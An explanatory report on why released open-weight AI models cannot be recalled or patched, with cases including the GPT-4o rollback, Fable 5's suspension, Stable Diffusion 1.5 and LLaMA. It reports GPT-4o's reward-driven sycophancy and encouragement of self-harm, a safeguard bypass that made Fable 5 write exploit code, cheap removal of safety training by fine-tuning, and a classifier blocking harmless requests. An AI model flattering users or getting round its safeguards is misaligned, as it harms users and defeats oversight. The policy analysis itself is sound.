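# Open-weight AI models and the loss of recall: why no one can withdraw or repair every copy

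## What recall and repair require, and what release changes

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download the file of numbers that makes it work. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Anyone who has the file can keep running it, whatever the developer or a government later decides. If the model has a fault, the developer can publish a repaired version, but it cannot take back the old version or make anyone install the new one.

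The numbers in the file are the model's weights. During training, a program runs the model on a vast number of examples and keeps adjusting the weights until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. The weights determine how the model behaves, as the NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, explained in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights. To run a model, a person needs the weights, some software and suitable hardware, which can be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a very large Meta model, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced precision, at a cost of about $200,000 before servers. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1, though, can run on a personal computer.

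The weights of a hosted model stay on machines that the provider controls, and users can reach the model only through a website, an app or an API (an interface for other programs). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, code and training data are free for any purpose. For recall, the important difference is between the fourth level, where customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) but never receive it, and the fifth, where they can download the weights. Whether the developer also publishes its data and code, as the term "open source" usually implies, makes no difference to recall.

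Companies also often run open-weight models as a service. Solaiman and colleagues list outside hosts for both Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3. Both are still open-weight models rather than hosted ones, because the service is only one way to access them.

A developer that has never let the weights out has exclusive custody, which means that one party, or a closed group acting together, controls every working copy. The group may include a cloud company or another partner, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams warned developers in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) to be careful about partners who have access to the weights. Theft could end exclusive custody without a decision to release the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

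### From hub to user to derivative

Release usually begins at a hub, a site where people download weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing the parentage of models, reports 2.9 million repositories there as of July 2026.

Users who download a model's weights have their own copy, and they often alter it. They may fine-tune it, quantize it (store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware), or merge it with other models by combining their weights. The altered model is called a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it adapts another model's weights in some such way; sharing the same architecture or code is not enough. If the maker of a derivative uploads it, other people can download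 it and alter it again.

Laufer and colleagues traced this for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The base model had eighteen direct descendants on the hub, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, but through them the family had grown to 146 derivatives over five generations by the time of the snapshot.

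That number is probably too low. The family trees depend on what uploaders chose to report about a model's origin, and *modelDNA* cites an earlier mapping project, the Model Atlas, which found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parentage. No count includes copies that nobody uploads again.

The tree makes repair harder than a count of copies suggests. If IBM found a fault in Granite 3.1 and replaced the file on its own page, the 146 derivatives would stay as they were. Someone would have to quantize the repaired weights again or repeat the fine-tuning on them, and in later generations that person would first need to know which ancestor had the fault. Even a written warning may not reach later generations. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards, the pages that describe each model, tend to become shorter and more formulaic from parent to child.

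Copies can also spread without a hub. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. The NTIA notes that BitTorrent's design prevents any one party from controlling the exchange.

### What a developer can do while it holds every copy

O'Brien and colleagues wrote the fullest early account of how a developer might correct a model already in use. Their measures range from blocking particular users, through hourly limits, filters and bans on certain uses, to shutting the model down. In their invented example, a company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour, which suddenly makes it practical to run autonomous programs on its model. Journalists then find that a political group has used such programs to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for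 everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, tells its customers what it has done, and starts to identify the culprits.

Every step in that story depends on requests passing through the company's own machines. O'Brien and colleagues say that such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. The table lists six powers that come with exclusive custody and what happens to each after a single copy gets out.

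| Power | While the developer holds every copy | Once one outside copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | It can log all requests and search them for misuse. | It can log requests to its own service and learns nothing of what the outside copy does. |
| Close accounts | A blocked user loses the model. | A blocked user can run the copy, or buy access from whoever does. |
| Add filters | The filters screen every request and every answer. | The copy's holder can leave the filters out. |
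| Replace the weights | All users get the new weights at once. | The holder keeps the old weights until it chooses to change them. |
| Return to an earlier version | The faulty version goes out of use. | The faulty version runs on wherever someone saved it. |
| End service | Nobody outside can use the model. | The service ends and the copy keeps working. |

In the preprint *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue against releasing the most capable models and give a similar list. They claim in the abstract that publishing such weights forfeits every safety lever the developer has after release, but in their fuller discussion they describe each lever as lost only "with respect to that copy". The second version is right, because a developer that has published its weights can still run its own service and can filter, patch or close it, which protects everyone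 who uses the model there. The developer loses control only over copies on other people's machines.

A company that downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it also has some control over its use. It can log its customers' requests, block some of them and add its own filters. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an API provider can identify and block users at any time, and this is true of any host, whether or not it trained the model. But no provider can monitor or block a person who runs a copy at home.

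Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that filters outside the model are trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. A developer can instead train safeguards into the model, and these take more effort to remove, but often not much more. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering can at best make the work burdensome. A holder can undo a repair to the weights in the same way, so it lasts on a given copy only as long as the holder wants it there.

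### Withdrawal, recall and patch

People use "recall" loosely for several different acts. This does no harm with a hosted model, because nobody outside the service has a copy, so ending the service stops both new and existing use. After the weights are released, stopping new use no longer stops existing use.

When a host withdraws a model, it stops supplying new copies. Yannic Kilcher trained a language model called GPT-4chan on posts from the forum 4chan and shared it on Hugging Face, which first restricted access to the model's page and soon afterwards disabled it. By then, users had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and several people had put up copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

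Recall means bringing back or disabling the copies already supplied. To recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, OpenAI would have to reach every machine that holds it. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. (Holders are surely fewer than downloads, since one machine may fetch the same file many times, but a download count gives no list of them.)

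When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. The developer of an open-weight model can offer a patch, but it fixes a copy only if the person running that copy chooses to install it. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

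The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight releases "are irreversible" and that there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Its wording carries some weight because more than 100 experts contributed to it, some of them nominated by over 30 governments and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. When a hub removes a model, copies become harder to find, which the report calls a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Determined malicious users can still get the model if somebody has stored it or uploaded it to another site.

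The irreversibility claim follows almost directly from how files work. The claim about casual users is empirical, and the evidence for it is thin. The report's only reference at that point is the GPT-4chan page, which shows that a hub can disable a download but not how many people gave up as a result. It seems likely that some did, and Solaiman and colleagues also think that removing weights from hubs can limit malicious access, but none of these works provides a count.

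The GPT-4chan case fits the other half of the claim better. In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one participant asked whether the disabled model's card could link to another source for the download. The tentative answer was no, since a link would defeat the purpose of limiting access. At the time, however, the card still listed checksums, short codes computed from a file, which let people downloading the model by torrent confirm that a copy from a stranger was identical to the original.

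Withdrawing a model can prompt people to copy it. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before removal. The notice was fair to uploaders, but it also gave everyone else a chance to download the models first. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face.

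### Correction authority

Correction authority is the power to change, restrict or shut off a model, whether or not its holder has a right to that power. A thief who copies a model's weights has correction authority over his copy, though few people would say he has a right to it.

One argument for making the developer a model's final overseer is that someone must be able to correct a model that goes wrong, only a party that controls the weights can do so, and only the developer controls them. O'Brien and colleagues come close to this argument when they advise leading developers to keep control over access, reasoning that corrections work only while the organisation controls the model. But their advice is practical and concerns staying able to act, which is a weaker claim than that the developer ought to decide.

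Released weights are a counterexample to the third step, because Meta is not the only company that controls Llama 3.1 405B. Any company with the file and enough chips can retrain its copy, put filters around it or switch it off, just as Meta can with its own. The step may still be true for a model that has never left its developer's machines, but whether it would then support the conclusion is a separate dispute.

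If the developer's authority over a released model does not extend to other people's copies, a natural guess is that each holder gains full power over its own copy and none over anyone else's. "Power" here means what a holder is technically able to do, which may include things that a licence or law forbids.

Either half of that guess could be wrong. The first half fails if holders cannot correct their own copies, either because they lack the skill or computing power or because nobody knows how to train the fault away. The second fails if someone can disable a copy on another party's machine, for instance through an expiry date built into the file or a decryption key that the developer keeps back. A government might also get the same result by ordering holders to disable their copies. The NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which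 affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. A regulator can find the owner of a data centre far more easily than it can find a laptop. The second half of the guess is therefore less secure for the biggest models than for models that run at home.

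## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o: recall and repair of models held by their developers

A developer that holds every copy of a model can repair it or shut it off for everyone at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 three days after release to comply with a US government order. OpenAI had found the fault itself and could return to a sound earlier version, but Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, and most of its customers had to use weaker models for nearly three weeks.

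### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them went to it for personal advice.

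The fault came from training. OpenAI prepares such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them on several signals, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone.

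Before the update launched, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days after the launch, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with finding the fault, while OpenAI mentions only its own monitoring and its users, though both may have played a part. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted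 to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025). The faulty version was in general use for about four days.

Users got the repair without installing anything, but they had not chosen the faulty update either. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, users could have declined both the update and the repair, and fewer people would have received the faulty version. When a developer holds the model, its changes reach every user, whether good or bad, so how well this arrangement protects users depends on how soon the developer notices a mistake. OpenAI noticed within days, partly because this fault was visible in ordinary conversation. A fault that rarely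 appeared could have stayed in general use for much longer.

### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had relatively few safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who found a small gap in them would most likely still reach something harmless.

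At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the US government. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes it as a private letter from the Commerce Department that required Anthropic to get US permission before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Steptoe attributed this broad reach to US export rules, under which giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

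The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself demand a general shutdown. But Steptoe interprets the directive to mean that Anthropic could have kept the models available only by obtaining licences for all the foreign nationals who used them, which it could hardly have done on a Friday evening.

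The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government was concerned that users could get around the guardrails and reach the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had led only to routine defensive work.

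On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of approved US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension, and said that access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. Those companies had also been selling access to the model, and the suspension covered their customers too. All the companies serving the model could stop together because only a closed group held it.

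### A repair to the filters

Anthropic repaired the fault by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour the Amazon researchers had described. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

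That figure covers one technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists others. Anthropic expects people to find more, since it thinks no developer can make a model fully proof against such bypasses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, experts in the department that imposed the controls thought highly of the safeguards even before the repair.

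The repair inconvenienced users because the new classifier flags more harmless requests than the old one during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many. It has promised to reduce these mistakes, but in the meantime programmers who get more refusals cannot go back to the old classifier.

Anthropic describes the repair as a change to the filters around the model and mentions no change to the weights. If the weights of Fable 5 were public, anyone running a copy could leave out both the new classifier and the original ones. They would then have something close to Mythos 5, because the two products share an underlying model. Even before anyone found a bypass, Anthropic needed control of the weights to offer the public a restricted version of a model whose full abilities it wanted to reserve for a few partners.

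Keeping control of the model also helps Anthropic find new faults. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps data from Fable customers for 30 days to study bypasses and stop attacks, and it admits that this policy has hurt it with customers. When copies run on other people's machines, the developer has to wait for someone to report a problem.

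### Kimi K2.7 and the limits of the order

Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. It names eight: five older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

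Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) states that the full weights are available on Hugging Face. Handy AI's newsletter article *Model Drop* confirms that "Kimi K2.7" and "Kimi K2.7 Code" are the same model and gives the release date as 12 June, the day of the order against Fable 5.

Copies soon spread beyond Moonshot's own page. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, posted K2.7 files in several sizes. Its *Kimi-K2.7-Code-GGUF* page showed 271,883 downloads in one month in the summer of 2026. The version Unsloth describes as lossless takes up 595 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but easily manageable for a company with its own servers.

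If Anthropic's test is right, the government switched off one model while another that could produce the same demonstration stayed available to anyone with the hardware. A letter to Moonshot would not have changed this. Even if the company had been willing to obey a US order, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

The other seven models on Anthropic's list were all hosted by American companies, so the government could have sent a similar letter about any of them. Anthropic's statement of 12 June confirms that the order did not cover its other models. The demonstration stayed available on those seven because officials did not act, and only K2.7 shows a limit on what they could have done. The test therefore gives more support to the criticism that the order was unwise than to the claim that open weights had made it futile.

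The test calls for some caution because Anthropic ran it and had an obvious interest in the result. It also concerned only one finding, and K2.7 does not match Fable 5 in general. In the six benchmark comparisons Moonshot published, K2.7 scored below GPT-5.5 on all six and below Claude Opus 4.8 on five, and Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If officials feared that the Amazon technique might give access to those abilities, K2.7's success in repeating one simple demonstration would not have reassured them, and a short suspension while experts checked would have been reasonable. Anthropic says the technique gave no such access. Gold describes the risks that the company and the government worked on as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was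 right.

### Criticism of the order

On the day it received the order, Anthropic criticized how the government had reached its decision. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on those grounds, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases of the most advanced models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

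Others shared Anthropic's concern about the law, though any company in its position might have raised it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips used to train one. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, the order raised questions about whether officials can legally use export controls to regulate access to a model at all. Gold concluded that the episode highlighted the lack of a consistent regulatory framework for AI.

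Critics also attacked the order's substance. In public posts quoted by Steptoe, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed-export controls "just absurd". Security specialists led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems, without a real risk to justify it. The order had supporters too. Steptoe cites an Axios report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had himself raised the concern with senior officials. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the Republican administration.

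The critics seem right about nationality at least. The fault was a way of getting past safeguards that would have worked for anyone, American or foreign. A rule against foreign users would have left it open to every citizen with an account, while shutting out foreign customers who had no interest in it. Anthropic's general suspension closed the gap for everyone, but only because the company could not apply the rule as written. The new classifier was the remedy that suited the fault, and it came after more than two weeks of work with the government.

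Anthropic later said that governments "have no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a newly found bypass. It has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. With a published scale, officials would at least have to explain what they thought was serious. But the scale would be more convincing if it had been drafted by people outside the companies whose models it covers.

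The order also suggests that a developer with exclusive custody of a model may not have the final say over it. Anthropic shut Fable 5 off because the government required it to, against the company's own judgment. Because Anthropic and its partners controlled every working copy, officials needed to send only one letter. OpenAI faced a milder intervention that same month, when it limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman as saying that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers". Exclusive custody concentrates the power to correct a model, so anyone who can give the custodian orders can use that power, for good reasons or bad ones.

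### GLM-5.2 and access that nobody can withdraw

When Fable 5 was suspended, customers lost the tool without notice and with no date for its return. While the model was still offline, Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model or supplier. Developers elsewhere saw a chance to sell an alternative.

The best known was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai released it the day after the order, under a licence that lets any business download the model and run it on its own hardware. Willison (2026) gives more exact dates in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on 13 June, and the weights followed on 16 June. Until the weights came out, GLM-5.2 was a hosted model like Fable 5, and Z.ai could have cut off any customer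 it chose.

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.2, which the research firm SemiAnalysis quotes, advertises "no regional limits, technical access without borders". The claim has some substance. The day after the weights came out, Willison found nine providers selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, so a customer who lost one could switch to another. No single company or government could end access for everyone. But few people could run the 1.51-terabyte model themselves, so most still depended on some company's servers and on the laws of the country where that company operates.

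It is less clear how far the order caused the release. Park calls the timing deliberate in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*, and Graylin and Rosenwasser say it was no coincidence. *GLM-5.2 Open-Sourced*, an announcement of the open release signed by jietang, called the sudden restriction of certain frontier models "deeply regrettable", so the order evidently shaped how Z.ai presented the model. The order cannot have been the reason Z.ai built the model, because training one of that size takes longer than four days. At most, it affected the release date and the decision to publish the weights, and Z.ai may well have planned both already.

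Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the order to do lasting damage to trust in American models, even though the government reversed it. They point to Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published its own open model that week, and to the Japanese lab Sakana, which promised customers advanced abilities "without the risk of export controls". Both had something to promote, and their announcements do not show how many customers left. The worry is still reasonable, because a business that builds on a hosted model accepts that the provider, or a government with power over the provider, may take it away. Before June 2026, that risk may have seemed theoretical.

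A business that downloads GLM-5.2 avoids that risk. But if researchers found a bypass in GLM-5.2 like the one in Fable 5, the business would have to find out about the repair and install it itself.

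## Stable Diffusion 1.5, LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Gemma: withdrawal after copies had spread

Developers have sometimes withdrawn a model after others had copied its weights. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its download page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that some people were using to make sexual images of children. By March 2026 people were downloading a single unofficial copy about 1.5 million times a month. Meta, Microsoft and Google have also each tried to cut off access to a language model, for reasons ranging from a leak to a senator's complaint. The four withdrawals ended some access but did not remove the copies people already had on their own machines.

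### Abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that make pictures from written descriptions. Its developers trained them on parts of LAION-5B, an index of links and captions for about 5.8 billion images hosted on other websites. A nonprofit called LAION compiled the index.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which reported on a search of the index for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, then searched for pictures that closely resembled the matches. Outside organisations checked these new candidates. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) put the total at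 more than 3,200 suspected images, or roughly one in every 1.8 million.

It is unclear how much so few images changed what the models could do. TechYes (2023) reports that, according to the Stanford researchers, abuse images in the training data do not necessarily influence a model's output, though the model may have learned something from them. The researchers worried especially about victims whose images appeared many times. A model can also produce abuse imagery without being trained on any, by combining what it has learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Before Thiel's search, researchers thought this was the only way models produced such imagery.

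The child-safety organisation Thorn, in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk because its training data had included sexual images of adults and harmless images of minors, as well as actual abuse material. If models can combine the first two, deleting 3,200 links and retraining would not have been enough to repair Stable Diffusion. The developer would also have had to remove either the pornography or the images of minors.

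### Why users kept version 1.5

By then, a version with most of the pornography removed had been available for over a year. Stability AI, the London company that took over development of Stable Diffusion, released version 2.0 in November 2022 after removing sexual images from the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explaining to users why he chose to remove them: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual or otherwise explicit material.)

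Many users objected. Creative Bloq collected complaints from users who said that the company had "nerfed" (deliberately weakened) the model and that they should decide for themselves whether to make explicit pictures. One person noticed that the filter also reacted to classical paintings. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a written request into numbers that guide the picture. The old encoder came from OpenAI, and Mostaque said that its training data had contained many celebrities and artists that the replacement's data lacked. Users could no longer get good results by asking for a picture in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name they had routinely included in requests. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users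 Expected—Or Wanted*, the loss of artists' names angered people most.

So the protests do not show how many people would have rejected the safety repair on its own. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, called version 2.0's pictures noticeably better and welcomed the higher resolution. Users had to weigh these gains against the losses, and could keep version 1.5 if they preferred it. Stability AI could not switch off version 1.5 the way OpenAI switched off the faulty GPT-4o when replacing it, so the repaired model had to compete with the faulty one for users.

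Mostaque also told critics they could put explicit content back by fine-tuning. He argued that adding material to a trained model is much easier than taking it out, so the company should publish a clean base and let users build on it. This is a reasonable argument for filtering the data before training, but it also means a user could install version 2.0 and then undo the repair.

On 25 August 2024, Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page on Hugging Face had 11,200 likes, while the page for Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1*, a revision of 2.0, had 3,810. Likes are a poor substitute for downloads, since people click once and seldom take a like back, but the gap is consistent with Thiel's finding that 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit imagery. He attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the later, more heavily filtered versions.

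### The removal of the official page

The Stanford researchers recommended that developers retire models like Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that distributors stop supplying them where feasible. Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions for download. But in the same article, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said that many people already had the model on their own computers, and "we can't take that back".

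Stability AI said that it had not released version 1.5 and hosted only filtered versions, so it had little to withdraw. The official page belonged to Runway, a New York company, and stayed up for another eight months. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed it in late August 2024. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody had been actively maintaining. That may be true, but the timing suggests that Harris's question had some effect.

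Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone changed the address. In muhammad-mujtaba-ai's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, a user told others to use another copy. Switching took little effort, because Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, on the page of one such copy, supplies a few lines of ready-made code with the new address.

One of the copies came from the makers of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models. They describe Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as an archive for purposes such as testing old models, and state that one file is identical to Runway's original. Testing is a good reason to keep a copy, because researchers need the original model to repeat an experiment. But the page has no warning about the abuse images, and when Runway removed the model, it gave no safety reason for them to pass on.

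Hugging Face's model list *Image Generation* shows how widely people were still using version 1.5 in March 2026. The list does not label its figures, but Hugging Face normally displays downloads over the past month. The most popular unofficial copy of 1.5 had 1.51 million and Comfy-Org's archive had 163,000. Together they had almost as many as Stable Diffusion XL, a larger and newer model from Stability AI, which had 1.78 million. The still newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had only 86,500. Version 1.4, which the removal had not affected, had 396,000.

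These figures show that an unofficial copy had become the usual source of the model. They measure downloads rather than people, and they do not show whether the removal reduced use, which would require comparing them with the traffic to Runway's page before August 2024.

The list leaves out most derivatives of 1.5 and applications with the model built in. Runway's removal affected neither, and both matter a good deal for this kind of abuse. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Three months after the removal, Thorn reported that other organisations had also found wide use of 1.5 for this purpose.

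Runway also did much less than Thiel had asked for. Deleting its own page left other users' pages up, and Runway had little ground to demand their removal because the model's licence lets recipients pass it on. Hugging Face could have removed every copy on its site, as it did with the official page of GPT-4chan, but it still listed at least three unofficial copies of 1.5 in 2026. The case is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if the main hubs all refused to carry a model.

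### LLaMA: a leak without a release

In March 2023, Meta tried to withdraw LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights each, which it had never offered to the public. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta began offering the models on 24 February to researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations. Researchers had to request access and agree to a licence that excluded commercial use. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package.

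According to Boughedda, a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". But the approval process could not have protected the weights for long unless every recipient kept its promise, because each approved institution held a working copy that Meta did not control. The NTIA mentions access for vetted researchers as a middle course between secrecy and open release. This can work if the researchers use the model on the developer's machines, but if they receive the weights, one careless or dishonest recipient can make the model public.

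Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta began sending takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes one that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made public. Meta claimed that the copies infringed its rights. It could do so because it had not allowed anyone to redistribute the model, an advantage Runway lacked.

The largest recorded success followed Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on 20 March. Meta complained of material that hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. The project in question had more than a hundred forks, which are users' own linked copies, and Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed in the same way. GitHub therefore acted against the whole network of 403 projects by the following day.

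GitHub could remove 403 projects at once because it ran the site and had a record of which projects were copies of which. BitTorrent had no equivalent company that Meta could ask to remove copies. Meta's requests made LLaMA harder to find on well-known websites and probably made businesses aware that using it would be risky, but Meta could not regain sole control of the weights. It later published the weights of successors such as Llama 3.1, which left most people with little reason to look for the leaked version.

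### WizardLM-2: withdrawal within hours

A team at Microsoft Research Asia released the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. The team explained that they had not released a model for months, did not know the new procedure well, and had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The board tests whether a model will do harmful things such as producing violent or disturbing content.

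WizardLM-2 was online for only a few hours, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded it in that time and uploaded it again to the same two sites. The outlet concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. Someone also put a compressed version, labelled as the original of 15 April, on Ollama, a service for running models on personal computers. Ollama's *WizardLM 2* page was still up more than a year later.

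The commercial host OctoAI had also been quick. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published that same week, it wrote that Microsoft had withdrawn the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI kept the model available to customers as an experimental service and ran its own toxicity test. Microsoft had stopped distributing the model because nobody had done this test, so OctoAI's response was sensible in a way. But OctoAI was now judging a model it was already selling, and Microsoft's safety board had no say in the result.

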